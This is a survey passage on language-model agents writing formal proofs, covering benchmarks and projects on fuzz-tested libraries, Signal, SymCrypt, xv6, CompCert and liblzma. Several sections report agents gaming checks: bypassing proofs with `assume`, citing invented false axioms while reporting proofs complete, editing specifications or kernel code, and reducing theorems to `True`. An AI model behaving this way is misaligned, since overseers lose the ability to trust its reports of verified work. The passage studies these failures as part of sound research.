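The software through which a model works also affects its score. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) reports results on 100 tasks from VeriSoftBench, a benchmark of proofs from Lean software repositories. With the same proof agent and reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 70 tasks through the coding tool OpenCode and all 100 through Codex. Because a score reflects the model, tools and budget together, a comparison between two papers can easily confuse their effects.

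### The same algorithms in three languages

Models scored far higher in Dafny than in Lean on the vericoding benchmark, but its three languages had different tasks, so the scores can't be compared directly. In *AlgoVeri*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) wrote equivalent specifications in all three languages for 77 textbook algorithms. They criticise the vericoding benchmark for having too many rudimentary tasks. Their own tasks are much harder, because correctness often depends on a whole data structure. For example, a red-black tree is a search tree that uses coloured nodes to stay balanced. It is fairly easy to prove that one rearrangement of its nodes keeps them in order, but harder to prove that an insertion keeps the entire tree balanced.

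With up to 15 rounds of repair, Gemini 3 Flash solved 40.3% of the tasks in Dafny, 24.7% in Verus and 7.8% in Lean. The model's mistakes help to explain the gap. In Dafny, it fixed its syntax within a few rounds and used the rest to work on the logic of the proof. In Verus, where code has to satisfy both Rust's rules and the verifier's, it was still making syntax and type errors in the last round. In Lean, it often cited nonexistent lemmas and misapplied many real ones. Dafny's SMT solver also fills in small steps that a Lean proof has to justify explicitly.

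The gap may since have closed for the strongest models. *P³* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a run that solved 48.1% of AlgoVeri in Lean, more than Gemini 3 Flash had solved in Dafny. Opus 5.5 did at least as well on VeriContest in Lean as in Verus. Zhao and colleagues found success rates close to zero on complex graph algorithms in every language, but by November 2026 Wesselink and colleagues had verified 37 algorithms in Dafny, including some of this kind. Those proofs came from a supervised project rather than a benchmark run, and the files contain more than 74,000 lines.

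### Freedom to choose the program

When the model writes the program as well as the proof, it can choose a program that is easy to prove. Li and colleagues illustrate this with programs that find the largest element of a list. One compares the first element with the largest of the rest, and its proof can divide the list the same way and use the two postconditions unchanged. Another goes through the list and keeps the largest number so far, like the Lean function in the previous section. Its proof needs a more general statement that is not in the specification, covering every number the program might start with. Li and colleagues had models plan the program and proof together before writing either. This solved 4.6 to 11.2 percentage points more tasks than the better of two simpler methods, depending on the model and benchmark.

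The same freedom lets a model avoid the hard part of a task. AlgoVeri's tasks require particular algorithms, so Zhao and colleagues had a second model check whether each verified program implemented the one requested. This check lowered Gemini 3 Flash's score in Dafny from 55.8% to 40.3%. Some of the rejected files used constructs such as `assume` to bypass the proof. Others met the specification with a simpler algorithm, such as union-find (a structure for tracking which items belong together) without the step that makes it fast.

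Breen and colleagues translated 250 contest problems into Dafny specifications, and AxDafny verified solutions to 56.4% of them, including 75% of the easy problems and 28% of the hard ones. They then compiled the 127 verified solutions to easy and medium problems into Python and ran them on the contest's own tests. None gave a wrong answer, but only 38 passed. The other 89 ran out of time or memory, and a product team would rarely accept such programs. The failures are partly due to Dafny's translation into Python, which produces slow code, but the specifications also contained no requirement on speed.

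Longer programs are also harder to verify. Bursuc and colleagues found that success fell as the model's solution grew longer, whereas specification length did little to predict success. Whole repositories remain difficult for some systems. *Vero* (2026) is a benchmark of 43 Lean repositories, including ten that none of the eight combinations of model and agent software solved.

### Proofs from existing projects

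Two tests use theorems that people had already proved in large verification projects. Zhang and colleagues trained AutoReal-Prover, a model with seven billion parameters, to prove theorems about the seL4 kernel in Isabelle. It is small enough for a company to run on its own machines. It proved 51.7% of 660 theorems held out of its training data. The best earlier result was 27.1%, by GPT-4 on a different selection of 340 theorems, so the figures are only roughly comparable. AutoReal-Prover had to write each proof without feedback from Isabelle. Given how much feedback helped elsewhere, its score is probably a poor guide to how a large model with a repair loop would do on seL4.

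Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, ran such a loop on Rocq projects. They gave Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, one lemma at a time and up to 30 attempts at each. Their software checked every attempt and blocked shortcuts, but let the agent choose its proof strategy. Their main target was Iris, a library for reasoning about programs in which several threads share memory. A single Iris lemma can take an expert hours or days. The agent proved all 4,257 lemmas in the library's four core modules. It also proved 217 lemmas about parts of Rust's standard library, and all 318 in a library on regular languages, where previous provers had proved about one in eight. Earlier systems for Rocq had proved 12% to 48% of the theorems in their respective tests.

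This is strong evidence that agents can now write difficult proofs, but the agent had a lot of help. People had already divided the theory into 4,257 correctly stated lemmas and put them in a workable order, and the agent could use earlier lemmas in its proofs. AutoReal-Prover also received the definitions and lemmas relevant to each theorem. Neither test required choosing the lemmas, which is a large part of an engineer's work on a project such as seL4, so an agent that can prove every lemma it is given may still be unable to do that work.

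### Leaked answers and flawed specifications

The models may also have produced some of these proofs partly from memory. Iris has been public for about a decade, so the human proofs may have been in Opus 4.7's training data. Many of DafnyBench's programs came from GitHub, where the missing annotations may still be available. VeriContest's Verus proofs have been public since May 2026, before the release of Opus 5.5.

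The Lean results on VeriContest are less open to this objection, because nobody had published Lean proofs of those theorems. Serbanuta and colleagues acknowledge that a model might have remembered a useful invariant from the Verus version, but it would still have had to build the Lean proof itself. Kan and colleagues ran a similar check on 72 lemmas that nobody had yet ported from the Rocq version of Iris to the Lean version, and the agent proved all of them. Memory may have helped, but it can hardly explain the whole improvement.

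Flawed specifications can raise or lower scores, because a trivial program meets a specification that is too weak and no program can meet one that contradicts itself. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of tasks that models had solved, and judged about 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% badly translated. Zhao and colleagues cite a report by the company Harmonic, which found errors in 10% of the specifications in Verina, a Lean benchmark that also supplied tasks for the vericoding benchmark.

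Even experts miss such errors. One VeriContest problem asks for the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 for both if the number is absent. An early version of its specification accepted −9 and −8 as an answer. Xie and colleagues found 60 incomplete postconditions by testing the specifications against deliberately wrong outputs, and had them corrected before publication.

In training, such flaws can produce most of an apparent gain. The training score of Tan's model at first rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but the model had learned to return 0 wherever a specification allowed it. After Tan removed the weak specifications and changed the training method, the success rate on unseen tasks rose only from 9.7% to 31.1%.

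A benchmark can also be easier than it looks because of how its creators chose the tasks. Xie and colleagues built most of VeriContest with an AI agent. If the agent failed to verify a problem within 20 minutes, an expert stepped in, and if the expert needed more than another 20 minutes, they discarded the problem. They also left out problems that needed features Verus doesn't support. A perfect score on VeriContest therefore covers only problems that an earlier agent, with some expert help, could verify within 40 minutes.

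### When the model also writes the specification

In VeriContest's second task, the model starts from the English description and has to write the specification, the program and the proof. In single attempts, GPT-5.5 wrote a correct program for 97.5% of the problems and a correct specification for 57.2%, but got all three parts right for only 6.8%. Even if it could prove every program, its specifications would limit its overall score to about 57%. The later Lean result doesn't cover this task, since Opus 5.5 received both the specification and the program. Newer models with feedback would probably write better specifications and proofs, but there seems to be no published score for them on this task.

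*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) tests the value of a good specification on real software. It builds on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues from Python projects, mostly bug reports. For each issue, a model has to change the code so that it passes hidden tests. The average fix changes two functions and 14 lines. *SWE-Proof* adds to each issue a formal specification of the corrected behaviour, a version of the corrected code in a language a verifier can handle, and a proof.

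Without a specification or a verifier, Claude Opus 4.8 passed the hidden tests on 85.0% of the issues. When it also had to write a specification, prove a program against it and submit a matching Python fix, it succeeded on between 84.0% and 85.4%, depending on the verifier. The proofs barely affected its success rate and didn't lead to better fixes. With the correct specification supplied, it succeeded on between 93.6% and 95.0%. Part of that gain came from learning which functions to change, which alone raised the share of fixes that passed the tests to 88.2%, compared with an average of 95.1% for the full specification. The rest must come from the specification's description of the correct behaviour.

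Ma and colleagues also had language models search for inputs on which the unaided fixes behaved differently from the official ones. After this audit, the success rate fell from 85.0% to 58.2%. The drop equals 26.8% of all issues, or nearly a third of the fixes that had passed, although the paper describes it as 26.8% of the passing fixes. Some of the differences the audit found may not be bugs, because a short issue report can leave room for more than one reasonable behaviour.

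The proofs in SWE-Proof are about a translation of the changed functions, not the Python code itself, and they rely on assumptions about the functions that the new code calls. Ma and colleagues tested these assumptions on many inputs and had models check that the translation matched the Python code. They describe the results of both checks as evidence rather than proof.

### Which of the four jobs the benchmarks test

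The table gives the highest single-system score on each task. The systems differ in model, tools and number of attempts, so the scores don't show which benchmarks are harder.

| Benchmark | Model receives | Model writes | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench | Specification and program | Annotations | 92.7% |
| Vericoding benchmark, 423 Lean tasks | Specification | Program and proof | 95.0% |
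| AlgoVeri, Lean | Specification and choice of algorithm | Program and proof | 48.1% |
| VeriContest, proof only | Specification and program | Proof | 100% (in Lean) |
| VeriContest, whole task | English description | Specification, program and proof | 6.8% (one attempt) |
| SWE-Proof, specification supplied | Issue, repository and specification | Program, proof and Python fix | 95.0% |
| SWE-Proof, no specification | Issue and repository | Specification, program, proof and Python fix | 85.4% |
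| seL4 theorems | Theorem and relevant lemmas | Proof | 51.7% |
| Iris core | Lemma and earlier lemmas | Proof | 100% |

These benchmarks all test whether models can write proofs. Only the whole task in VeriContest, the version of SWE-Proof without a specification, and Stanford's *VeriBench* also test whether they can write specifications. In *VeriBench*, agents had to state theorems about Python programs, and they covered at most 16% of what the reference specifications required.

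The benchmarks test modelling very little, since most tasks need as little of it as `Largest` did. SWE-Proof comes closest, because the language model has to represent Python functions in another language and may have to choose assumptions about the surrounding code. None of the benchmarks requires a model of a processor, of memory as C programs use it, or of the hardware assumptions behind a kernel proof.

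No benchmark here tests maintenance. Such a test would start with a verified system, change the code or the requirements, and measure how much of the old proof the model could keep and how long the repair took. SWE-Proof involves changes to existing software, but that software had no proofs to repair. None of these scores shows how much work a model could save on a repair like the one seL4 needed after a small optimisation.

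## Can language models verify software that is already in use?

Yes, but so far language models have been used to verify only selected properties of selected parts of such software. In the autumn of 2026, three teams published machine-checked proofs about open-source libraries, the encryption in the Signal messenger, and Microsoft's cryptographic library SymCrypt. Language-model agents wrote most of the proofs. The benchmarks in the previous section mostly supplied a finished specification, but these teams had to find their own, drawing on existing tests, the security goals of Signal's protocol, and published standards.

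### How a fuzz test becomes a theorem

Fuzzing means running a program on large numbers of random inputs to see whether any of them makes it crash. Google's OSS-Fuzz service does this for open-source projects. Each project maintains short programs called fuzz tests, which receive a string of bytes and pass it to the library. A fuzz test for a C version of `Largest` might look like this:

```c
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
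  if (size == 0) return 0;
  uint8_t m = largest(data, size);
  for (size_t i = 0; i < size; i++)
    assert(data[i] <= m);
  return 0;
}
```

The fuzzer calls this function repeatedly with different data. If `largest` reads outside the list, or if an element exceeds the result, the program crashes and the fuzzer reports the input.

A proof can also cover the inputs that the fuzzer never tries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its Frontier Red Team, which works on security, and the formal methods company Theorem used Claude to write such proofs. They covered 239 fuzz tests from 123 libraries. The procedure, as Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Pre-QED*, a critique of the project, goes as follows:

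1. The researchers compile the library and the fuzz test into one executable for RISC-V, an open processor design. Extra checks in the executable turn invalid memory accesses and other undefined behaviour into crashes.
2. A program combines the executable with formal models of a RISC-V processor and a Linux process, and generates the theorem. In essence, it states that the executable exits normally on every input smaller than 64 MB. Nobody writes any part of it by hand.
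3. A Claude agent writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checks it.
4. If the agent finds a real bug, it patches the library. The pipeline then generates a new theorem about the patched version, and the agent proves that instead.

A proof about machine code doesn't need a mathematical account of C, and producing one was among the first challenges for CompCert. Each RISC-V instruction does one small, well-documented thing, such as adding two numbers. The proof also largely avoids relying on the compiler, because any mistake the compiler makes ends up in the executable being verified. The compiler still has to insert the extra checks correctly, since without them an invalid memory access might not cause a crash.

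The proofs are very long. The Russian news site OpenNET, in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), reports about 600,000 lines of Rocq for an executable of 18,000 instructions, or roughly 33 lines per instruction. Together, the proofs total about 180 million lines. A typical proof is therefore three times as long as the original seL4 proof, although it establishes much less. Lim and colleagues list the token cost, the cost of all the text the model has to process, among the things that must come down before such proofs can become routine.

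The theorem also applies to only one executable. Most phones and computers run versions of these libraries compiled for ARM or x86 processors, usually without the extra checks. A bug in the C code would tend to show up in every version, so the proof is good evidence about the others, but it doesn't cover code that a library uses only on those processors.

### Bugs, patches and limits

The agents found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. Some appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which a fuzzer is unlikely to try. OpenNET mentions a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. The overflow is now listed in the public register of vulnerabilities.

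The agent is allowed to change the library, so it could make the theorem easy to prove by removing whatever is hard to verify. The researchers therefore penalised patches, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and had every patch logged and audited. Where the agent did patch a library, the theorem holds for the patched version, so it gives users no assurance until they receive the patch.

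The 64 MB limit is a setting that the researchers could raise by generating the theorem again and repeating the proof. The restriction to a single thread is harder to remove. When several threads share memory, the result can depend on the order in which they run, and the model of Linux used in these proofs doesn't describe that. Within the model, the proofs cover every response the operating system might give and every way it might arrange the program in memory.

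Anthropic and Theorem chose the same property for every library. The rest of the specification came from the people who wrote the fuzz tests, usually for a different purpose. People still have to trust the fuzz tests, the form of the theorem, the models of RISC-V and Linux, and Rocq. One careful review of the models covers all 239 proofs, but each fuzz test needs its own review.

### What the fuzz tests leave out

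The fuzz test for `largest`, for example, checks that no element exceeds the result, but not that the result occurs in the list. A function that always returns 255, the largest value a byte can hold, would pass on every input, and an agent could prove that it does.

Lim and colleagues, whose group has a decade of experience in fuzzing, are more concerned about functions that a fuzz test never calls, or calls in only one way. Their example is a small library that opens a stream of bytes, reads from it and closes it. The read function should limit each request to the number of bytes that remain, but it mistakenly uses the size of the whole stream as the limit. Suppose the stream has 64 bytes and a program reads 40 of them, then asks for 40 more. Only 24 remain, but 40 is less than 64, so the function copies all 40 and reads 16 bytes past the end. The fuzz test opens the stream, reads once and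 closes it, so it never triggers the bug, and the theorem about the test is true even though the bug remains.

This library is invented, but real fuzz tests also leave out many functions. Lim and colleagues examined 29 of the 32 libraries with public proofs and measured the share of each library's functions that appear in its fuzz test. The average was 22.1%, but a few high values raise it, and the median was 9.4%. The share was 58.0% for zlib, a compression library, and 6.5% for cJSON, which reads a common data format.

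This measure probably overstates the gap. It gives no credit for functions that the library calls internally, and in a library like cJSON, the function that reads untrusted data matters far more for security than most others. Two libraries score 0%, although their fuzz tests presumably run some of their code. Still, a label such as "verified" on one of these libraries would easily mislead a programmer who uses the library in a way the fuzz test doesn't.

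Lim and colleagues propose a different kind of test program, which reads its input as a list of instructions such as "open", "read 40 bytes" and "close", and skips any that would break the library's rules. A proof about this test program would cover every program that uses the included functions according to those rules. Agents wrote such test programs for the 29 libraries, including 89.3% of a library's functions on average. The researchers found new bugs when they ran the test programs as ordinary fuzz tests.

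Lim and colleagues have published the programs as challenges for others to prove. The proofs will be harder, because the agent has to find an invariant that describes the library's state after any permitted sequence of calls. They also left out OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, two widely used cryptographic libraries. Each has more than 2,000 functions, so a test program covering them all would be too long for people to review properly.

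### Signal's encryption

Messenger users mainly want nobody else to read their messages, so not crashing is a modest goal. Google DeepMind tried to prove something closer to what users want. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*, announced AlphaProof Code, a system of agents that verified Signal's core cryptographic protections down to machine instructions.

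The agents worked on a small command-line program built with libsignal, Signal's reference implementation, and compiled for 64-bit ARM processors. The program sets up a session between two people and exchanges messages. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the proofs don't cover all of libsignal, and they exclude key generation. This exclusion matters because encryption is useless if an attacker can guess the keys. Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, recall a faulty change to Debian's version of OpenSSL that made key material guessable.

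The theorems concern PQXDH, the handshake in which two devices agree on their first key, and the Triple Ratchet, which keeps replacing keys as messages go back and forth. They state that:

- an attacker can't read messages or forge them;
- someone who steals the current keys can't use them to read earlier messages (forward secrecy);
- after such a theft, the conversation becomes secure again once the devices have exchanged new keys (post-compromise security).

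These results cover attackers with ordinary computers and assume that the basic cryptographic operations are secure. They use a computational model, in which an attacker may run any practical algorithm and the proof must show that its chance of success is negligible. A separate, weaker result covers attackers with a future quantum computer. It applies only to the secrecy of the handshake and uses a symbolic model, which assumes that encryption is perfect and nobody can decrypt a message without the key.

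DeepMind's researchers also restored two old bugs, one at a time, in test versions of the program. In both cases, the agents produced a machine-checked proof that the program violated one of the symbolic security theorems. These proofs show that the theorems were strong enough to rule out the two bugs, whereas a failed proof attempt could have meant only that the agents weren't good enough. They are weaker evidence about other kinds of bugs, and they don't test the computational theorems.

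Published counts of the proof's length differ. The summary of Kohli and Chaudhuri's announcement gives over three million lines of Lean. *AlphaProof Code* (Schock, 2026), an article published within minutes of the announcement, gives over six million, and EconoTimes cites about 6.5 million from the accompanying paper. DeepMind edited its page about an hour after Schock's article appeared, so it may have switched to a stricter way of counting. The proof is at least 115 times as long as the part that people have to trust, and 250 times as long by the paper's count.

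The trusted part is about 26,000 lines long and contains the security specification and a model of the processor's instructions. It is much shorter than the proof but more than five times as long as seL4's abstract specification. An error anywhere in it could change what the theorems mean.

DeepMind's experts decided which properties to prove. Newzroom dot Africa's *AI agents produced machine-checked proofs that Signal's encryption code meets its security* (2026) also describes the properties as ones the team specified. Signal's staff gave feedback on the method, and its technology chief, Ehren Kret, said the work had increased his confidence in the code. The agents flagged about 1% of the codebase for people to examine more closely. DeepMind has released the files, so outside experts can check the 26,000 lines.

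DeepMind says the work took four weeks, whereas similar projects have taken teams of experts years. Four weeks is elapsed time, so it isn't directly comparable with seL4's 20 person-years.

### Cryptographic standards and SymCrypt

SymCrypt is the main cryptographic library in Windows. Its programmers write it for speed and for several kinds of processor, not for ease of proof. Ho, Fournet and colleagues verified Rust code from the library with very few changes (*Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, 2026). Their tool Aeneas translates each Rust function into a Lean function, and agents then prove theorems about the translation. Rust's ownership rules let the translation leave out pointers and memory, which makes verification much easier than it would be for C.

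One of their examples comes from ML-KEM, an encryption standard that should withstand quantum computers. ML-KEM does arithmetic with remainders modulo 3329, and a small function computes the remainder of any number below 6658. To avoid a division, it multiplies the number by 1,290,168, drops the last 32 binary digits of the product, and subtracts 3329 times the result from the original number. For 5000, dropping the digits leaves 1, so the function returns 5000 − 3329 = 1671. The theorem states that for every number below 6658, the function finishes without an error and returns the right remainder. This reduces to three facts about whole numbers: the second multiplication doesn't overflow, the subtraction doesn't go below zero, and the result is correct. Lean proves all three automatically.

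The specification comes from standards published by NIST, the American standards institute, and the IETF, which sets internet standards. Ho and colleagues copied the structure of each standard line by line where they could, so that a reviewer can compare the two side by side. They even kept clumsy loops that they could have simplified. The result is short compared with everything around it:

| Part | Lines |
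|---|---|
| Text of the standards | 25,729 |
| Core specification in Lean | 2,827 |
| Rust code | 16,680 |
| All Lean files, including proofs | 237,160 |

Agents helped write the specification, but experts had to design and review it. Experts also reviewed the main theorems before the agents began the proofs. After that, an agent needed human approval to change a specification, an assumption or the program.

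People also had to model the special processor instructions that fast cryptographic code uses. The team described 133 of these operations and related helpers. For 122 of them, they wrote an ordinary Rust function, usually copied step by step from the manufacturer's manual, and they tested such functions against real processors. For the other 11, they stated the behaviour as an assumption in Lean.

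Unlike the other two projects, this one relies on the compiler being correct, because its proofs are about Rust code and not machine code. It also relies on Aeneas translating correctly. The proofs don't cover side channels, such as small differences in running time that can reveal a key. Microsoft looks for those with other tools, which give no formal guarantee.

The team found only minor flaws, and not all of the code is in use. SymCrypt includes the verified code for SHA-3 and ML-KEM, but not the team's experimental code for five other groups of algorithms, which makes up about 7,400 of the 16,680 lines.

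When the work began, largely without AI, the team needed about six months to verify one layer of ML-KEM. By September 2026, formalising, implementing and verifying another algorithm took about a week of an agent's time and a few days of human review. Ho and colleagues decline to calculate a productivity gain from this comparison because their tools improved along with the models.

### Why these targets

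The teams may have chosen these targets because each already had a specification or a property that was easy to state. If so, the results would be a poor guide to what models can do for software whose requirements nobody has written down.

The fuzzing project fits this explanation best, because its whole method was to reuse an existing statement. To prove more than the absence of crashes, its researchers used a standard. OpenNET reports a proof that the zlib code in the Linux kernel follows RFC 1950, which defines the compressed data format. The SymCrypt work also started from standards, and the CompCert port described in the first section started from theorems already in Rocq.

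Sun and colleagues ran a more direct test on curve25519-dalek, a cryptographic library that Signal uses and that three people had spent five months verifying in Verus. They kept the preconditions and postconditions of the library's public functions, as well as a set of trusted definitions and mathematical facts, and removed the proofs and the specifications in between. Their system, built on Claude Code, reconstructed everything they had removed in 11.4 hours for $467. It left the executable code unchanged and couldn't look up the original proofs. This suggests that once the outer specification exists, the rest of the verification can be very cheap. However, the $467 didn't replace all 15 person-months of labour, because the system started from contracts and definitions that people had already written.

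Even with a specification, the agent needed strict supervision. An early version of the system reported 97.1% of the proofs complete. An audit found that 11 of these proofs relied on axioms the agent had invented, all but one of which were false, and that five others broke proofs elsewhere in the library. The instructions forbade both, but no program enforced them. The only rule a program enforced, a ban on changing the specification, held in all 451 rounds. When the researchers gave the same model a fresh start on the 11 failed properties, it found and proved corrected versions of all of them for $45.

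Signal is a less clear case. Researchers had stated its security goals long before 2026. *A formal security analysis of the Signal messaging protocol* had already modelled its original handshake and the Double Ratchet, an earlier way of replacing keys. In *An Analysis of Signal's PQXDH*, Bhargavan, Jacomme and colleagues (2023) analysed the newer handshake with two verification tools and worked with Signal to fix the problems they found. *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* (Bhargavan, 2025) reports similar work on a new quantum-resistant ratchet, from its design to the code. DeepMind therefore didn't have to work out from scratch what security should mean for Signal. But DeepMind's theorems still rest on 26,000 trusted lines that connect those goals to machine instructions, so the specification was far from ready to use.

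There were probably other reasons for these choices besides the availability of a specification. Attackers target cryptographic code and code that reads untrusted files, so proofs are worth more there than in most software. Such code is also fairly self-contained, because it takes in bytes and returns bytes, and its behaviour depends little on users or other systems. Important, self-contained code also tends to have standards and fuzz tests, so we can't tell from three projects which reason mattered most.

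The fuzzing method could be used much more widely than the other two, because almost every program is meant to run without crashing and a fuzz test is short. A proof that a payroll system never crashes would be of some use, but to prove that it pays people the right amount, someone would first have to write down the pay rules, with all their exceptions, in a form that a proof checker can use.

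## How much expert labour do the best-documented projects still take?

In the best-documented projects, experts no longer write the proofs, but an expert still directs the work. Three 2026 projects published more about the human work than DeepMind did for Signal: a proof of the xv6 operating system, the CompCert port mentioned in the first section, and a proof of part of the compression library liblzma.

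### What 6,058 prompts were for

xv6 is a small Unix-like operating system for teaching, with a kernel of 6,657 lines of C and assembly. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, verified the compiled kernel in 102 days with Claude Code agents. Their main theorem is about what appears on the console. If the user types `echo hello world`, for example, the system can print only "hello world" or one of a few listed errors. For this to hold, the kernel has to load the right program, keep processes from corrupting one another, and preserve its files through power failures. The theorem covers several other commands too, but it doesn't guarantee that the system ever responds.

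The proof has about 1.6 million lines of Rocq. Tools generated a fifth of them and agents wrote the rest. Rocq checks the proofs, so the two researchers didn't have to read them. They still had to state the theorem correctly, and its meaning depends on 4,627 lines of their own definitions and about 21,000 lines of the official model of a RISC-V processor.

They also counted their own instructions from Claude Code's transcripts, about 9% of which are missing. The two of them typed 6,058 prompts, or about 59 a day. Most were short orders such as "finish the consoleintr proof". The median length was 13 words and the mean was twice that, so a minority of long prompts must account for much of the text. In the long prompts, they made design decisions, telling an agent which abstraction to use or rejecting one it had proposed. In response, the agents ran for 2,153 hours and made about half a million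 tool calls. The Claude subscriptions cost less than $3,000, not counting rented computers.

### Designing the abstractions

Kaashoek and Zeldovich found that agents were good at proofs but "not at all good" at introducing abstractions, which are definitions that let later proofs ignore detail. For the file system, the agents specified what every function did to the contents of individual disk blocks. The specifications became long and fragile, and the agents could not finish the proofs. The researchers then made them define inodes (the records that describe files), directories and a directory tree, and write the specifications in those terms. The agents then completed the proofs.

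The researchers had to step in like this many times, for example over page tables, interrupts and each kernel thread's stack. They also had to work out much of the reasoning about concurrency, such as which parts of the proof may rely on which facts about shared memory. Once a function had a clear specification and invariants, the agents could usually prove it correct.

When a goal was vague, an agent could spend days adding lemmas without making progress. The researchers say that in each such case they had not fully understood the problem themselves. They stopped the agent, threw away its work and started again with a more precise goal. Three parts of the project took three attempts each. In another case, an agent changed the kernel's code and added an axiom to get around a bug it had not recognised.

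Some of the experts' work was closer to management. Early in the project, each function's specification and proof were in the same file, and agents sometimes changed the specification to make the proof easier. The experts put them in separate files, which made it clearer to the agents what they were allowed to change.

The researchers did not always supervise closely enough. At one stage, the theorem about recovery from crashes assumed that every reboot began with a fresh copy of the original disk, so it proved nothing about whether files survive a crash. An agent had recorded this problem in a long design document, but the researchers had not read all of it. They found out only when they asked whether every part of the project was complete.

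Agents took over some of the design work. One spent about two days revising its plan for a difficult proof about the disk cache. The researchers then had two other agents review the plan. After about ten rounds of review in a few hours, the first agent finished the proof in about two hours. The reviewing agents found the flaws in the design, but people had to notice that the first agent was stuck.

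### Adapting the proofs when the code changed

The work exposed ten bugs in the kernel, which the researchers fixed. Because the proof is about the compiled kernel, even a small change to the C code can move addresses throughout the program and break many proofs. The project moved 26 times to a new version of xv6, and the transcripts show how much work 25 of these updates took. The median update took 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts. The 25 updates together took 39.5 hours, or 1.8% of the agents' total running time.

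The longest update took 12.2 hours. The C code had gained a new check, so a specification had to change as well as the addresses. Updates to the official processor model took between 0.8 and 10.9 hours.

The xv6 updates took very little work compared with the person-year that seL4 needed after one small optimisation, but most of them were mechanical. Kaashoek and Zeldovich say that changing existing specifications was the slowest part, because so many files depend on them. While proving the theorem about `echo`, they repeatedly found that a system call's specification was too weak, and each round of revision took about an hour.

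The repair described in *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (2026) is closer to what happened at seL4. CertiGC is a verified garbage collector, which reclaims memory that other programs no longer need. Its proofs relied on an invariant that became false when the collector had to support programs that modify existing data. Repairing them took 59.3 hours of agent activity and 415 human prompts, or about seven an hour. Agents can apparently handle moved addresses almost alone, but they still need a lot of supervision to repair proofs after an invariant breaks.

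### Porting CompCert

The expert who directed the port of CompCert from Rocq to Lean gave far less technical help. In about six weeks, this expert sent the agents 1,071 messages, not counting greetings and acknowledgments. Wang and colleagues sorted them by purpose:

| Purpose | Messages | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow and coordination | 951 | 88.8% |
| Technical review and discussion | 117 | 10.9% |
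| Technical direction | 3 | 0.3% |

One of the three technical directions was a tentative suggestion that an agent corrected. The other two concerned the register allocator, the part of a compiler that decides which values to keep in the processor's registers. Only one of the three overrode an agent's recommendation.

The coordination work included planning, and 238 of the 951 messages set or changed a plan. The expert also decided to stop the automatic proof runs when 471 of the 4,908 required proofs were unfinished, and to guide agents through the rest file by file. Before the proof work began, the expert had waived some of the planned checks on the translated statements. These decisions required judgement about risk, even if they contained no proof ideas. The exact shares are somewhat uncertain, because language models did the initial sorting and the boundary between workflow and technical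 discussion depends partly on how each is defined.

The agents first translated CompCert's definitions and theorem statements and left most of the proofs for later. The first audit found that they had reduced 1,091 statements to `True`. The same mistake in the Lean theorem about `largest` from the second section would look like this:

```lean
theorem start_le_largest : True := trivial
```

Lean accepts the proof because `True` needs no evidence, but the theorem is no longer about `largest`. Compiling the files could not have exposed the mistake, and the build that was supposed to cover the whole project had compiled none of the translated files anyway. The reviewing agents found the empty statements by comparing the translation with the Rocq original. Reviewing and repairing the definitions and statements used about 59% of all recorded tokens, more than twice as many as the automatic proof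 runs.

This comparison is the main reason a port is easier than a new proof. A new project has no correct version of the 1,091 statements to check against. The original also shows that the theorems can be proved, which invariants hold, and which lemmas lead to the result. Kaashoek and Zeldovich had to work out much of this for xv6. Finally, developers can run the old and new compilers on the same programs. Wang and colleagues compared the intermediate code for more than 18,000 programs, at nine stages of compilation, and found no differences.

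Kaashoek and Zeldovich saw the same contrast when they had an agent port their entire finished xv6 proof from Rocq to Lean. The port required far less supervision than the original work.

A port can still contain hard technical problems. CompCert describes some programs that never stop using infinite sequences of events, and Lean has no direct equivalent of the Rocq construct that represents these sequences. The agents designed a replacement and proved that it supported the arguments that depended on it. Wang and colleagues report that the agents proposed and implemented solutions to all the technical problems of this kind that the team had identified in advance.

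Adapting an old proof to a new problem falls between a port and a new proof. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, Paraskevopoulou (2026) had Claude Code prove the correctness of one step of CertiCoq, a compiler for Rocq's own language. The template was the proof of a closely related step, which had taken experts several months. The agent produced about 7,800 lines in roughly 96 hours, and no human wrote any of the proof. It also found a counterexample showing that one part of the old technique would not carry over. However, Paraskevopoulou had co-written the template, so she knew what a good proof should look like.

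### Approving specifications for liblzma

liblzma is the compression library behind the widely used xz tools. Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST*, divided the work more strictly than the other teams. People wrote and reviewed the models and specifications. Agents wrote the proofs and could not change a specification. If an agent concluded that a statement was impossible to prove, it had to stop, explain why, and propose an exact correction for a person to review.

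In one such case, an agent could not complete a proof because a loop invariant allowed too many states. The decoder processes data in chunks, some compressed and some not, and can pause partway through a chunk when it runs out of input. The invariant describes which combinations of states can occur when the loop resumes. The agent had to prove that the decoder would never go on to copy uncompressed data while an inner decoder was only half prepared, but the invariant allowed that combination.

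The agent then argued from the C code that the combination could never occur. Only a compressed chunk leaves the inner decoder half prepared, and copying is never the next step for such a chunk. The person responsible for the specification reviewed this argument and approved a stronger invariant, which agents had to prove at nine places in the code. That person's single decision required knowing both the C code and the proof well enough to judge whether the agent was right.

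People also had to make sure their models described the real program. The team recorded the decoder's state during actual runs and compared it with the model's predictions, which led to six corrections before the main proofs began.

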